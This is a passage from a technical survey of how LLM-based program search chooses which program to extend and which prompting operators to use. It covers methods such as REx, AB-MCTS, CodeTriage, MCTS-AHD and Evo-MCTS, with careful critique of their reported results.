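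Comparing every program at every step takes almost no time. On the single-cell task, Aygün and colleagues' search over 500 programs took about seven hours, or roughly 50 seconds per program, while ranking 500 numbers takes a tiny fraction of a second. They attribute ERA's lead over AIDE on the Kaggle benchmark to its ability to backtrack to earlier programs. This is plausible, but the two systems differ in more than their selection rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of backtracking.

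### REx: a bandit that gains arms

*Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues) also keeps all programs in a single list, but it chooses among them probabilistically. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, where each program is an arm and extending it is one pull. The reward is 1 if the new program solves the task and 0 otherwise. Every pull also adds an arm, because the new program can itself be extended.

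Their method, REx, estimates θ, the chance that one more refinement of a given program will solve the task. It describes its uncertainty about θ with a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1:

θ ~ Beta(1 + C·h, 1 + C·(1 − h) + N)

Here h is the share of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed refinements so far, and C sets how strongly h counts. REx draws one random θ from each program's distribution and extends the program with the largest draw. This technique, called Thompson sampling, selects each program with the probability that it is the best choice, given the results so far. The rule takes about ten lines of Python.

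The mean of the distribution is (1 + C·h)/(2 + C + N). Tang and colleagues print 2C instead of C in the denominator, which does not follow from their distribution. With C = 20, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts with a mean of 17/22 = 0.77, and one that passes 60% starts with 13/22 = 0.59. After seven failed refinements, the stronger program's mean drops to 17/29, just below 0.59, so the weaker program, if it has not been refined, becomes slightly more likely to be selected. A larger C would make the search stay longer with the stronger program. Because the draws are random, every program keeps some chance of being selected.

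REx treats starting over as another option by including an empty program among the candidates. Extending it means writing a solution from scratch. Its distribution is Beta(1, 1 + N), so its mean starts at 0.5 and falls to 1/(2 + N) after N failed attempts. If the existing programs are poor or have already been extended many times, REx chooses the empty program more often and the search becomes wider. The user therefore doesn't have to fix the number of initial programs.

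Tang and colleagues tested REx on competition programming problems, visual puzzles and loop invariants, which are logical conditions needed to verify software. They compared it with three simpler rules: greedy, which always refines the program that passed the most tests; breadth-first, which fills the tree level by level; and fixed-width, which generates a set number of programs and then refines each one in turn. REx solved the most problems in every area, though usually by a modest margin once all methods had used their full budget. The larger gain was in the number of model calls. REx needed about half as many on the hardest programming problems and between a fifth and a half as many on loop invariants, but it saved none on introductory programming problems.

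The fixed-width rule came close to REx on the hardest programming problems and on the puzzles, but it was the worst method on loop invariants and introductory problems. A fixed search shape is therefore risky, because users rarely know beforehand which kind of task they have.

The reward in REx depends on the task having an endpoint, which in bug fixing is a program that passes every test. In an open-ended task such as forecasting, no program counts as a solution, so every refinement is recorded as a failure, even one that sets a new record, and N becomes a plain visit count. The rule still runs, since a record-breaking child is added as a strong new arm, but θ no longer estimates a real probability of success. REx also requires scores between 0 and 1.

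Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) adapt REx to such a task in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*. Their language model writes programs that predict what an agent will see in a partly hidden environment, and the score is a log-likelihood, which has no limits that map neatly to 0 and 1. They keep the growing collection of programs but replace the Beta draws with UCB1, the bandit formula that UCT builds on. In each round they choose one parent and ask the model for several revisions of it.

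### AB-MCTS: deciding between wider and deeper

Adaptive branching MCTS (AB-MCTS) walks down the tree from the root, without a fixed number of children per program. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki et al., 2025) gives every program an extra option, called the GEN node, for asking the model to write a new child. At a program with three children, the search can enter one of the three branches or choose GEN to add a fourth. If it enters a branch, it faces the same kind of choice one level down. The walk stops when the search chooses GEN or reaches a program with no children, and the model then writes a new program from that point.

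UCT cannot choose between generating a new child and extending an existing one, because its formula needs a value and a visit count for each option, and a child that does not exist yet has neither. Inoue and colleagues use Thompson sampling instead. For each option, a statistical model predicts a probability distribution over the score of the program that the search would eventually produce by choosing it. The search draws one score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw.

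The two versions of AB-MCTS predict the score of a new child differently. AB-MCTS-M uses a mixed model, which assumes that each branch has its own average score, around which its scores vary, and that the averages of neighboring branches vary around a shared mean. If three branches have averages of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, the model predicts a fourth near 0.50 with wide uncertainty, so GEN, the option to start a new branch, will sometimes produce the highest draw. If the averages are 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, a new branch would probably score much like the others, so GEN offers little chance of a large gain.

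AB-MCTS-A needs less computation. It groups all existing children under a single option called CONT, for "continue", and the search first chooses between GEN and CONT. After the evaluator scores a new program, the search passes the score back to the GEN node that produced it and to that node's ancestors. Each GEN node's statistics therefore include only the scores of children it produced.

Progressive widening also lets a program gain children, but the decision depends only on the numbers of visits and children. It would give the three branches at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 a new sibling at the same time as the three near 0.50. Inoue and colleagues point out that it was designed for games, where each move is unique and the search has no information about untried moves. In program search, all children of a program come from the same model and prompt, so the scores of existing children help predict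 the score of the next.

Inoue and colleagues compared the methods with 128 model calls per problem. The standard MCTS in their test added five children at each expansion. With GPT-4o as the model, the methods solved these percentages of problems on two programming benchmarks and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles:

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
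| Refining one program repeatedly | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| Standard MCTS | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| AB-MCTS-M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
| AB-MCTS-A (Beta version) | 38.7 | 40.4 | 14.0 |

AB-MCTS had the best average rank over these benchmarks and two models, but its margins were small. Independent sampling did best on ARC-AGI with both models, and standard MCTS was narrowly best on LiveCodeBench with DeepSeek-V3, at 43.2% against 43.0% for AB-MCTS-M. AB-MCTS had a clearer advantage when Inoue and colleagues extended the ARC-AGI test to 512 calls, where independent sampling began to level off and AB-MCTS overtook it. The results support adaptive width mainly as protection against choosing the wrong search-tree shape, since each fixed method did badly in at least one test.

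### Sampling parents by rank

Evolutionary systems usually have no tree to walk. They draw parents at random from a population and give better programs a higher chance. FunSearch bases this chance on raw scores, through the exp(s/T) formula, so its temperature has to match the scale of the scores. Rank-weighted sampling avoids this by using positions. Two common weightings for a program in position r, where r = 1 is the best, are

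p(r) ∝ 1/r^a  and  p(r) ∝ 1/(r + M)

where a sets how strongly the draw favors the top and M is the size of the population. For ten programs, 1/r (the first formula with a = 1) gives the best program 34% of the draws and the worst 3%. The second formula gives them 14% and 7%, which is close to choosing evenly. Setting a to 0 in the first formula removes all preference, and a large value makes the search almost greedy.

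These weights don't depend on how often a program has been visited, so a program with 200 failed children is as likely to become a parent as it was at the start, unless a better program pushes it down the list. In ERA, the same failures would steadily reduce its bonus. Rank-weighted search therefore has to get its variety elsewhere, for example from separate islands or from prompts that combine several parents. But it is simple, and no single program can take over the search. The top program gets 34% of the draws, so even if it ranks first by luck, two thirds of the calls go to other programs.

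### What the rules assume about noise and cost

In a game, each further visit to a move adds another playout, which makes the move's average score more accurate. In program search, each visit produces a different program, and the parent keeps the score from its first evaluation. UCT, ERA and REx all treat that score as exact. Their visit counts record how often the search has tried to improve a program, so a high count is not evidence that the program's score was right.

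Using the best score instead of the average also removes the statistical justification for the UCT bonus. The term √(ln N/n) describes how far the observed average of n independent results may lie from the true average, so it doesn't apply to a best score. The bonus still spreads visits across programs, but users have to find its weight λ by trial, and there is no particular reason to prefer the textbook value of √2.

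AB-MCTS is less sensitive to a noisy evaluator because it fits a distribution to many scores in a branch, so one lucky result raises the branch's estimate without replacing it. Inoue and colleagues still assume that the evaluator is reliable, which they list as a limitation. To avoid relying on small score differences at the end of the search, Six and colleagues draw the final program at random from those scoring within one standard deviation of the best.

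Every rule above also counts each candidate as one visit, whether it trains for ten minutes or crashes after two seconds. Inoue and colleagues acknowledge that they count only model calls and suggest including real costs in future work. In a pipeline where running times vary widely, a user could compare the expected gain per minute, though none of these formulas does so.

Which selection rule looks best can depend on whether search effort is measured in programs or output tokens. In *Make Every Expansion Count*, Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) built complete trees of attempted bug fixes in advance and replayed different selection rules on the same 5,001 trees. AB-MCTS needed 14.59 new programs on average to reach one that passed every test, the fewest of any existing rule. REx used the fewest output tokens. Choosing at random needed 16.54 programs, so AB-MCTS saved only 12%.

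The saving was small partly because of how the test was set up. Each tree had at most four levels of repairs and exactly three proposed fixes per program, and every tree contained a solution. AB-MCTS therefore couldn't use its main strength, which is adding more children where they are needed. Still, the result suggests that a clever selection rule may gain little in a short search with few options.

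### Learning the priority from earlier searches

Scores and visit counts do not show why a program fails. Two programs may each fail 30% of their tests, one because of a single small error and the other because of several interacting faults. Sharony and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to read the failure itself, and their system, CodeTriage, uses it to decide which repair to try next.

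In this set-up, the main model first describes several possible edits in words, before writing any code. The small model reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and one proposed edit. It then predicts how many successive edits it will take to reach a correct program by that route. If F(m) is the predicted probability of a fix within m edits, and b is the number of edits still allowed along that path, the priority of the edit is

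s = (1/b)·(F(1) + F(2) + … + F(b))

Suppose the search can make four more edits. For edit X, the predicted chances of a fix within one, two, three and four steps are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40. For edit Y, they are 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50. Y is more likely to succeed within four steps, but X has the higher priority, 0.36 against 0.25, because its successes tend to come sooner. The search compares all untried edits in the tree, as ERA compares programs, and takes the one with the highest priority.

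Sharony and colleagues trained the model on 22,690 complete repair trees from 4,537 Python problems. Some branches reached the depth limit without a fix. The training treats these branches as needing more steps than the tree allowed, rather than as impossible to fix.

On the 5,001 test trees, CodeTriage needed 11.54 new programs on average, 21% fewer than AB-MCTS, and it used 12% fewer output tokens than REx. Tests on separate trees suggest that the text matters. The search needed 16% more programs without the test output and diagnosis, 22% more without the proposed edit, and 45% more without either. Comparing edits across the whole tree also helped. The search needed 13.32 programs with a model trained only to rank edits of the same program, 12.20 with one trained to rank edits across different programs, and 11.79 with the full method.

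The gains were smaller when Sharony and colleagues used the same trained model with eleven other language models not used in its training. With 16 new programs allowed per problem, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx solved 83.8%. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 36 programs, CodeTriage beat the best existing rule by 0.9 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the eleven models. Some of these models fix most bugs within one or two attempts, which leaves little for a selection rule to improve.

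A learned priority is worth considering when a team runs many similar searches and can record them. Sharony and colleagues collected 12.2 million tested programs. When they cut the training data to 1%, the average number of programs needed on validation trees rose from 11.90 to 14.67. Training on trees from the weakest of their four repair models gave the best results on hard bugs, because those trees contained more long routes to a fix. All the experiments used Python programs with a definite pass mark. A search for a better forecast or a faster algorithm has no final fix to count the steps to, so it would need a different training target, such as the size of the next improvement.

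## Asking the model for a new program: mutation, crossover and other operators

After the selection rule picks a program, the pipeline builds a prompt from it. The operator determines which existing programs the prompt includes and what kind of change it requests. Depending on the operator, the model may return a tuned copy of the selected program or a different algorithm.

### The main operators and their prompts

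Zheng and colleagues give MCTS-AHD six operators. Every prompt describes the task, names the function to write, lists its inputs and outputs, and asks for a one-sentence design followed by the code. The rest of the prompt depends on the operator.

One of their tasks was the traveling salesman problem, with heuristics that build a tour one city at a time. A program from that search scores every unvisited city and moves to the one with the lowest score. The score adds three terms: 1.2 times the distance to the city, 0.6 / (1 + the city's average distance to the other unvisited cities), and the length of the remaining tour if the program went to that city and then always to the nearest unvisited one.

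The prompt for a parameter mutation contains this program and an instruction to change its settings, here the values 1.2 and 0.6. The prompt for a mechanism mutation contains the same program and an instruction to write new mechanisms or equations. The model might add a fourth term that penalizes leaving an isolated city behind. Neither prompt includes the program's score.

A fresh draft prompt includes no existing program, and MCTS-AHD uses it only once, to write the first program. The other starting programs come from diverging crossover, which shows the model existing programs with their scores and asks for one with a totally different form, so the parents serve as examples of what to avoid. The search uses this operator again whenever it adds a child to the root, showing the model two to five programs from different branches.

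Elite crossover shows the model the parent and one of the ten best programs so far. The model is asked to list the ideas that may explain the elite program's performance, then to write a program that keeps the parent's form and uses those ideas. MCTS-AHD samples the elite program using the nearly even 1/(r + M) weighting from the previous section.

Path reasoning gives the model every distinct program between the selected node and the root, with its score, and prompts it to identify which ideas clearly helped. If one edit on the path raised the score and the next lowered it, the prompt includes both results.

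Each time the search expands a leaf, it runs each of the two mutations twice, and the elite crossover and path reasoning once each, which gives six new programs. Removing path reasoning or either mutation made results worse on at least one task.

MCTS-AHD also makes a second, much shorter model call for every program, asking for a description of the finished code in a few sentences. The model's first description, written before the code, may not match it, which matters because later prompts show the description alongside the code. On a knapsack task, where the functions are short, 1,000 evaluations took about 1 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens and cost about $0.30 with GPT-4o-mini.

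The gravitational-wave search described earlier also uses sibling crossover, which draws on the other children of the same parent. In one call, the model reads written notes on those siblings, with their scores, and makes three to five concrete suggestions. In a second call, it writes a program that carries them out. The search also prompts the model for changes to a program's structure near the root of the tree, better numerical techniques further down, and changes to the mathematics from level five.

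The repair operator shows the model a failed program and its error message. The message covers only the error that stopped the program, so a candidate with three bugs may need three repair calls.

### Getting variety out of one prompt

Two children of the same parent are often nearly identical, because the model receives the same prompt each time. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a recurring observation in the field that language-model mutation pulls programs toward particular structures. Designers have added mechanisms to preserve diversity since the earliest such systems.

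Varying irrelevant parts of the prompt helps the model find a correct program. *SFS* (Light, Wu and colleagues, 2025) drew ten solutions from GPT-3.5 for each of 164 Python problems. With identical prompts, at least one of the ten was correct for 75.0% of problems. That share rose to 81.9% when each prompt opened with a different line of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky", and to 87.5% when each gave a different programmer personality, such as "You are a perfectionist". GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the gains may differ in size for current ones.

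In a tree search, Light and colleagues first ask the model for several ways to improve the parent program, then have it write each child by implementing one of them. They found that the model suggests varied improvements in words even when its code barely varies.

Other systems filter out duplicates after the model generates them. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) converts the editable code into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar programs lie close together, and compares it with those of the stored programs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. This check is much faster than a long evaluation.

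### Reflection on past results

Reflection gives the model the history of the search, either as a summary of what has worked or through tools for looking up earlier programs. Yoo, Zeng and colleagues tested both with their system CoCoEvolve in *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026). On a signal-processing task, the best score was 0.66 when the model saw only the parent, 0.71 with a summary, 0.75 with lookup tools and 0.77 with both.

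Their second task was to improve an AI agent that answers questions about payment data. On 150 held-out questions, the final agent got 116 right when the search used only the parent, 99 with a summary, 119 with tools and 137 with both. Each figure comes from one run. When Yoo and colleagues repeated the search with both, the agent got 114 right, slightly fewer than with the parent only. The apparent gain of 21 questions from using both is therefore smaller than the 23-question difference between two runs of the same setup.

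The summary alone may have hurt because its scores were partly estimates. One program scored 0.18 when first measured and later appeared in the summary at 0.40, and without the lookup tools the model could not inspect that program.

### Small edits and whole-file rewrites

A model can return a complete new program or only the lines that change. *LEVI* (2026) switches to small edits when the parent is large. The model then returns pairs of text blocks, the old lines and their replacement, with at most 5–20 lines per block. Rewriting a 1,000-line program at ten tokens a line takes 10,000 output tokens, while replacing ten lines takes about 200. But the old lines must match the file exactly, including spaces, or the pipeline cannot apply the edit.

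Rewrites let the model reorganize a program in one step, but they can break working code. They can also change code that should stay fixed, which makes reward hacking possible, so *ShinkaEvolve* checks after each rewrite that the locked regions are unchanged.

Several systems mix rewrites and small edits. *CUCo* (2026) requests mostly rewrites early in the search and mostly small edits later, when it also lowers the sampling temperature to make the model's output less random. This schedule, like the decaying exploration factor in MCTS-AHD, requires knowing the search budget in advance. *EvoX* (2026) instead has its search strategy choose local refinement, structural variation or an unrestricted change at each step.

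### How far an edit moves the program

The size of an edit does not reliably predict its effect. In a trading program that buys when the price is above its average, replacing ">" with "<" changes almost every decision, while renaming all the variables rewrites much of the text without changing any decisions.

Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2027), in *ELMER*, measure the effect directly. Their programs read hourly market data and give four yes-or-no signals, for entering and leaving long and short positions. The behavioral displacement between parent and child is

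d = (hours on which their signals differ)/(hours tested)

If the two programs differ in 120 of 1,000 hours, d is 0.12. Siper and colleagues divided their training examples into low, medium and high displacement, with cutoffs at 0.165 and 0.466.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to make changes of a requested size. To make training examples, they damaged good trading programs step by step, ran the versions to measure displacement, and reversed the steps so that each example showed an improvement. The model edits a plain-language description of the strategy and then translates it into code. In a second training stage, it compared several children of one parent and learned to prefer the child whose displacement was closest to the center of the requested range.

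The comparison covered 252 searches of 1,000 evaluations each, 36 for each of seven systems. The correlation between requested and measured displacement was 0.82 after both training stages and 0.31 after the first stage alone. It was 0.02 for a model that saw the words "low", "medium" and "high" but had not been trained on measured displacement. Adding "make a small change" to a prompt may therefore do little, although a larger model might follow such a request better.

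The requested strength also changed the kind of edit. Parameter changes made up 86.4% of low-strength edits, 35.5% of medium ones and 0.46% of high ones. High-strength edits mostly replaced market indicators, swapped comparisons or restructured the program.

Editing the description was also safer than randomly editing the program's syntax tree, as classical genetic programming does. Among working child programs, 9% of those made by editing the description lost more than one point of Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, compared with 14% of those made by editing the syntax tree. The full system raised its validation score faster than the other systems, but its lead over an equivalent model that edited code directly was small and only just statistically significant.

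Faster search did not produce better strategies on held-out data, where the average Sharpe ratio was 0.45 after both training stages and 0.48 after the first stage alone. The evidence for controlling displacement is therefore limited to search speed in a single domain.

### Combining whole ideas

Crossover usually merges two programs within one search. Aygün and colleagues used it between searches to combine finished methods for single-cell data integration, the task of merging measurements of individual cells from different laboratories to remove technical differences while keeping biological ones.

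A crossover experiment with ERA started with 11 methods that ERA had already developed. Nine followed published methods from the benchmark, one followed a further paper, and one came from a search without advice. For each of the 11 × 10/2 = 55 pairs, a language model compared the best programs and explained their main technical similarities and differences. This explanation went into the prompt of a new search, with an instruction to combine the best parts of both. Each new search wrote 500 programs.

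Of the 55 hybrids, 24 beat both parents, 22 beat only one, and nine lost to both. If a hybrid were simply another program of the same quality as its parents, about a third of them (18) would beat both parents and another third would lose to both. The hybrids did better than that, and the clearer difference is how few lost to both. But they were no more likely than the 11 methods they came from to outperform every published method on the public leaderboard. Of the hybrids, 29 of 55 did so, compared with 6 of the 11 original methods.

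The COVID-19 forecasting results favor recombination more strongly, with 11 of 26 hybrids beating both parents. Over a three-week test, ten hybrids outperformed the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, while only one of the eight models they were built from did. The best pairs joined different kinds of model, such as one based on how disease spreads and one based on recent trends.

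The search can also combine methods without being asked to. Aygün and colleagues' best single-cell program came from a prompt to implement BBKNN, a method that links each cell to similar cells in every batch of data. On its 429th attempt, ERA added a step before BBKNN that used ComBat, another published method, to remove simple differences between batches. The resulting program scored 14% higher than the best published method. Aygün and colleagues modified the code by hand and confirmed that the ComBat step was critical to the gain.

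### Operators that run and debug code

All the operators described so far make one or two model calls and leave testing to the evaluator. In newer systems, the operator is an agent, a model that reasons, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it submits a program. It can inspect the data, try a change on a small sample and fix a crash before the candidate goes to the evaluator.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 Kaggle competitions with eight GPUs. The score is the percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place.

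| Operator | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Single call | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Difference | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.3 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that single calls are inefficient but do not impose a hard limit on performance. The search passes output and error messages from one attempt to the next, so over many attempts it slowly does what an agent does within a single attempt. The evidence is weak, because each average comes from three runs and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two sets of runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, as large as the biggest gap. The actual error is somewhat smaller because both versions faced the same competitions.

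Yoo and colleagues found much larger gains on a geometry problem. The task is to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible relative to the area they span. The average score was 0.0260 with a single-call operator, 0.0270 with an agent that could edit its candidate but not run it, and 0.0307 with an agent that could do both. In one run, about a quarter of the single-call edits lowered the score, often because the model had replaced large parts of a working program. About one in eight edits lowered it for the agent that couldn't run its candidate, and 4% did for the agent that could.

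These comparisons gave each operator about 100 iterations, which favors agents because the count leaves out the tests they run within an iteration. On the payment-data task, the full agent ran about 32 commands per iteration, many of them tests. Part of the drop in harmful edits also comes from the agent discarding bad versions before submitting one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave both versions the same time and hardware, which may explain why they found a smaller gap.

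Agents do not always outperform a single model call. Aygün and colleagues tried several agent-based configurations while designing ERA, but kept the one-call operator because it scored highest on their Kaggle benchmark. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and stronger models may make better use of an agent's extra steps.

*AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent control of selection as well. The agent decides which earlier versions to read, what to change and when to run the evaluator. Chen and colleagues used it to speed up attention, the central calculation in most language models, on NVIDIA GPUs. In seven days it explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions, each at least as fast as the one before. The final code was up to 3.5% faster than NVIDIA's own library. In a separate test on other GPU code, the system did about 31% better than the strongest of three evolutionary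 systems given the same amount of time, though the systems may have spent different amounts on model calls. Chen and colleagues also report that such an agent can run out of ideas or repeat edits that don't help, so a supervising process detects this and suggests new directions.

### Choosing an operator

The token counts in this table are illustrative. They assume 500 tokens for the task description, 1,000 for each program shown and 100 for each note or error message. The agent makes 30 calls, and each call adds 500 tokens that every later call rereads.

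| Operator | Purpose | Prompt tokens | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draft | Start a new line of search | 500 | Repeats the same standard solution |
| Parameter mutation | Tune a design that works | 1,500 | Keeps adjusting constants after gains stop |
| Mechanism mutation | Add a new idea to a program | 1,500 | Breaks parts that worked |
| Diverging crossover | Find a different design | 2,500–5,500 | New design scores badly before tuning |
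| Elite crossover | Bring in ideas from a top program | 2,500 | Programs grow alike |
| Path reasoning | Learn from a line of edits | Up to 10,500 | Close relatives offer few new ideas |
| Sibling crossover | Compare variations on one parent | About 2,600 with five siblings, in two calls | Stays close to the parent's design |
| Reflection | Reuse lessons from the whole search | 100 more per past result | Treats a lucky score as a rule |
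| Repair | Rescue a program that crashed | 1,600 | Fixes the crash but not the idea |
| Agent | Test and debug before submitting | About 260,000 | Spends many calls on edits that don't help |

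## Joining tree search and evolution in one system

A hybrid system keeps its programs in a tree, uses a tree-search rule to choose which one to extend, and generates its children by mutation and crossover. The two methods combine easily because a tree search can expand a node with any procedure that produces a new program.

### The whole loop in pseudocode

The user supplies `evaluate`, which runs a program and returns its score. `ask_model` builds the prompt for an operator and returns the program the model writes.

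```
add_child(parent, operator, examples):
    program = ask_model(operator, examples)
    score   = evaluate(program)
    t       = t + 1
    if the program failed: return
    attach program to parent, with value = score and visits = 1
    update the elite set
    for each node from parent up to the root:            # backup
        value  = highest value among its children
        visits = sum of its children's visits

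t = 0
create an empty root and add the starting programs under it

while t < T:
    lambda = lambda0 * (T - t) / T
    node   = root
    while node has children:
        if node.visits ^ alpha >= number of children:    # widening
            add_child(node, a crossover, programs from other branches)
        node = the child with the highest UCT value
    for each operator in the expansion list:
        add_child(node, operator, the programs it uses)

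return the highest-scoring program in the tree
```

The walk down the tree, the widening test and the backup come from tree search, while the operators and the elite set come from evolutionary algorithms. The two methods connect through `examples`, the list of programs that go into the prompt. A crossover prompt can include programs from any branch, so a new program in branch A can use an idea from branch B. The backup follows parent links only, so if the new program scores well, the search raises the value of branch A but not branch B.

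Failed programs count toward the budget T. Otherwise, a program whose children all crashed would still count as having no children and keep its high value, so the search could return to it forever.

The loop becomes a plain tree search if every prompt includes only the parent program and its ancestors, and an evolutionary algorithm if a random draw from the elite set replaces the walk from the root.

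### MCTS-AHD step by step

MCTS-AHD follows this loop closely. It starts with four programs under the empty root. Each expansion adds 2k + 2 children, where k is the number of times each mutation runs, so k = 2 gives six. The run ends after 1,000 evaluations of at most 60 seconds each.

At the start, all four programs have one visit and equal exploration bonuses, so the search expands the best one. This adds six children with one visit each, and because a node's count is the sum of its children's counts, the program's count rises from 1 to 6. Each further expansion of a childless program adds five visits to the root. After three expansions, the search has tested 22 programs and the root has 19 visits. Since √19 is more than 4, the root's current number of branches, the next walk adds a fifth branch by diverging crossover. Inside the tree, a program with six children gets a seventh only at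 36 visits. The root ends a full run with about 30 branches.

Zheng and colleagues compared MCTS-AHD with FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), using GPT-4o-mini and three runs per method. The table gives the average gap, which for tours is the extra length over near-optimal tours from a specialized solver, and for bin packing is the number of extra bins over a theoretical lower bound. The simple rule is visiting the nearest city next for tours and best fit for bin packing.

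| Method | Traveling salesman, 50 cities | Traveling salesman, 100 cities | Online bin packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 22.6% | 24.9% | 2.40% |
| FunSearch | 12.0% | 13.9% | 0.99% |
| EoH | 12.7% | 14.5% | 1.17% |
| MCTS-AHD | 9.7% | 11.8% | 0.89% |

With GPT-3.5-turbo, MCTS-AHD had a smaller lead over EoH on 50 cities, with a gap of 11.8% against EoH's 12.6%. The bin-packing figure is an average over six test sets. MCTS-AHD won or tied on the three with bins of capacity 100, but another method did better on each of the three with capacity 500. The tour heuristics all add one city at a time, which limits their quality. A neural network trained for the task had a gap of 0.4% on 50 cities, but 20.5% on 200.

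The ablations removed one component at a time and measured the gap on 50-city tours and a knapsack problem. The full system had ten runs and every other version had five.

| Version | Traveling salesman | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.7% | 0.059% |
| Without progressive widening | 12.1% | 0.064% |
| Without path reasoning | 11.9% | 0.062% |
| Without parameter mutation | 11.7% | 0.061% |
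| Without the second description call | 11.6% | 0.061% |
| Without exploration decay | 11.6% | 0.064% |
| Without mechanism mutation | 10.9% | 0.083% |
| Initial exploration factor 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 12.1% | 0.034% |

The ablation differences are small compared with the noise. The full system averaged 9.7% over three runs in the main comparison and 10.7% over ten runs in the ablation. If both tests used GPT-4o-mini, chance moved the average by one point, while the largest ablation effect on this task is 1.5 points. Doubling the exploration factor hurt results on tours as much as removing widening did, but it nearly halved the knapsack gap.

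The ablations also don't separate the tree from the evolutionary operators. After the start, widening triggers diverging crossover, so removing widening removes part of both. No version in the table keeps the six operators but draws parents from a population. Zheng and colleagues list a hybrid of tree search and populations as future work.

Results with newer models further weaken the case for tree search over evolution. *A2DEPT* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reran the older systems on four optimization problems, with three runs per method. With DeepSeek V3.2, the average gap across the four problems (lower is better) was 19.2% for MCTS-AHD, 18.8% for EoH and 19.4% for ReEvo, a population-based system that adds written reflections on past programs. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gaps were 20.6%, 19.6% and 19.7%. MCTS-AHD still beat FunSearch, which averaged 23.0% with DeepSeek and 23.9% with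 Gemini.

The rerun may be unfair to MCTS-AHD. Every method was limited to 500 model calls, and MCTS-AHD makes two calls per program, one of them only for a short description. If the description calls counted toward the limit, MCTS-AHD tested about 250 programs, a quarter of its original budget.

### Evo-MCTS and the gravitational-wave result

Wang and Zeng built Evo-MCTS for the gravitational-wave task described earlier. It starts from a simple detection program and creates ten variants. Each round of expansion then runs five parent crossovers, two path-wise crossovers, one sibling crossover and two point mutations. The tree can be at most ten levels deep.

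Parent crossover shows the model a weaker and a stronger program from different levels, with notes from a second model, DeepSeek-R1, on what the stronger program does better. Path-wise crossover first extracts techniques that recur along a line of ancestors, then prompts the model for a program that builds on them. Point mutation shows the model the current program and the best one so far, so it resembles MCTS-AHD's elite crossover more than a single-parent mutation.

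The backup is also more cautious than in MCTS-AHD. A parent's value moves only part of the way toward its best child:

Q(parent) ← (1 − γ)·Q(parent) + γ·(highest Q among its children)

With γ = 0.5, a parent node with a value of 1,000 whose best child scores 2,000 rises to 1,500, so one lucky program has less influence on nodes higher in the tree.

Wang and Zeng compared average scores over at least five runs for each version:

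| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evo-MCTS with o3-mini | 2,670 |
| Evo-MCTS without domain knowledge in the prompts | 1,245 |
| Evo-MCTS with GPT-4o instead of o3-mini | 1,071 |
| MCTS-AHD | 1,678 |
| ReEvo | 1,083 |

One paper that combines tree search and evolution treats MCTS-AHD as pure tree search and ReEvo as pure evolution, and concludes that the combination beats both. Its system leads MCTS-AHD by 59%. But MCTS-AHD already uses mutation, crossover and an elite set, so that comparison is between two hybrids with different prompts.

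The domain knowledge in the prompts might explain all of Evo-MCTS's lead. The prompts included advice to use adaptive thresholds, wavelets (short wave patterns used to find brief signals) and statistics that resist outliers, all of which appear in the winning program. Without this advice, Evo-MCTS scored below MCTS-AHD. Wang and Zeng describe the model set-up as identical across the three systems, but this doesn't make clear whether the baselines received the same advice.

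Evo-MCTS's lead of 990 over MCTS-AHD could also be due to chance. Its five runs ended at about 5,240, 3,500, 2,500, 1,100 and 900, and the standard error of their mean is about 800.

The headline gain of 20.2% over specialist methods comes from the best program of the best run, which scored 5,241 against 4,359 for Sage, the strongest specialist program. The other four runs finished below Sage. Wang and Zeng don't say so outright, but the comparison also appears to use the seven days of recordings that guided the search. The winning program's score in the comparison, 5,241.37, is identical to its score during the search, and the comparison's lowest false-alarm rate, 4.3 a month, is the lowest that seven days of data can measure. Because the search picked this program for its score on those days, the comparison favors it. Scores tended to carry over to a separate day of recordings, but the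 20.2% gain was not measured on that day.

The best run offers some evidence that ideas moved between branches. The Savitzky–Golay filter, a smoothing method, first appeared at evaluation 333, in a program ten levels deep. The winning program, from evaluation 486, uses the same filter but is only four levels deep, so it cannot descend from the earlier one. The model either saw the filter in a prompt or came up with it again independently.

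### Crossing the winners of separate searches

In ERA, Aygün and colleagues keep tree search and evolution separate by crossing only the winners of finished searches. Both parents are therefore already well tuned, which avoids crossing a good idea with a half-finished one.

The drawback is the number of programs required. The 55 single-cell crosses took 27,500 programs in total, and starting from 20 methods instead of 11 would mean 190 crosses. The hybrids that beat both parents also benefited from 500 further attempts. Continuing the search from each parent alone for another 500 programs would show how much of the gain comes from crossing.

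### A tree or parallel chains, depending on the task

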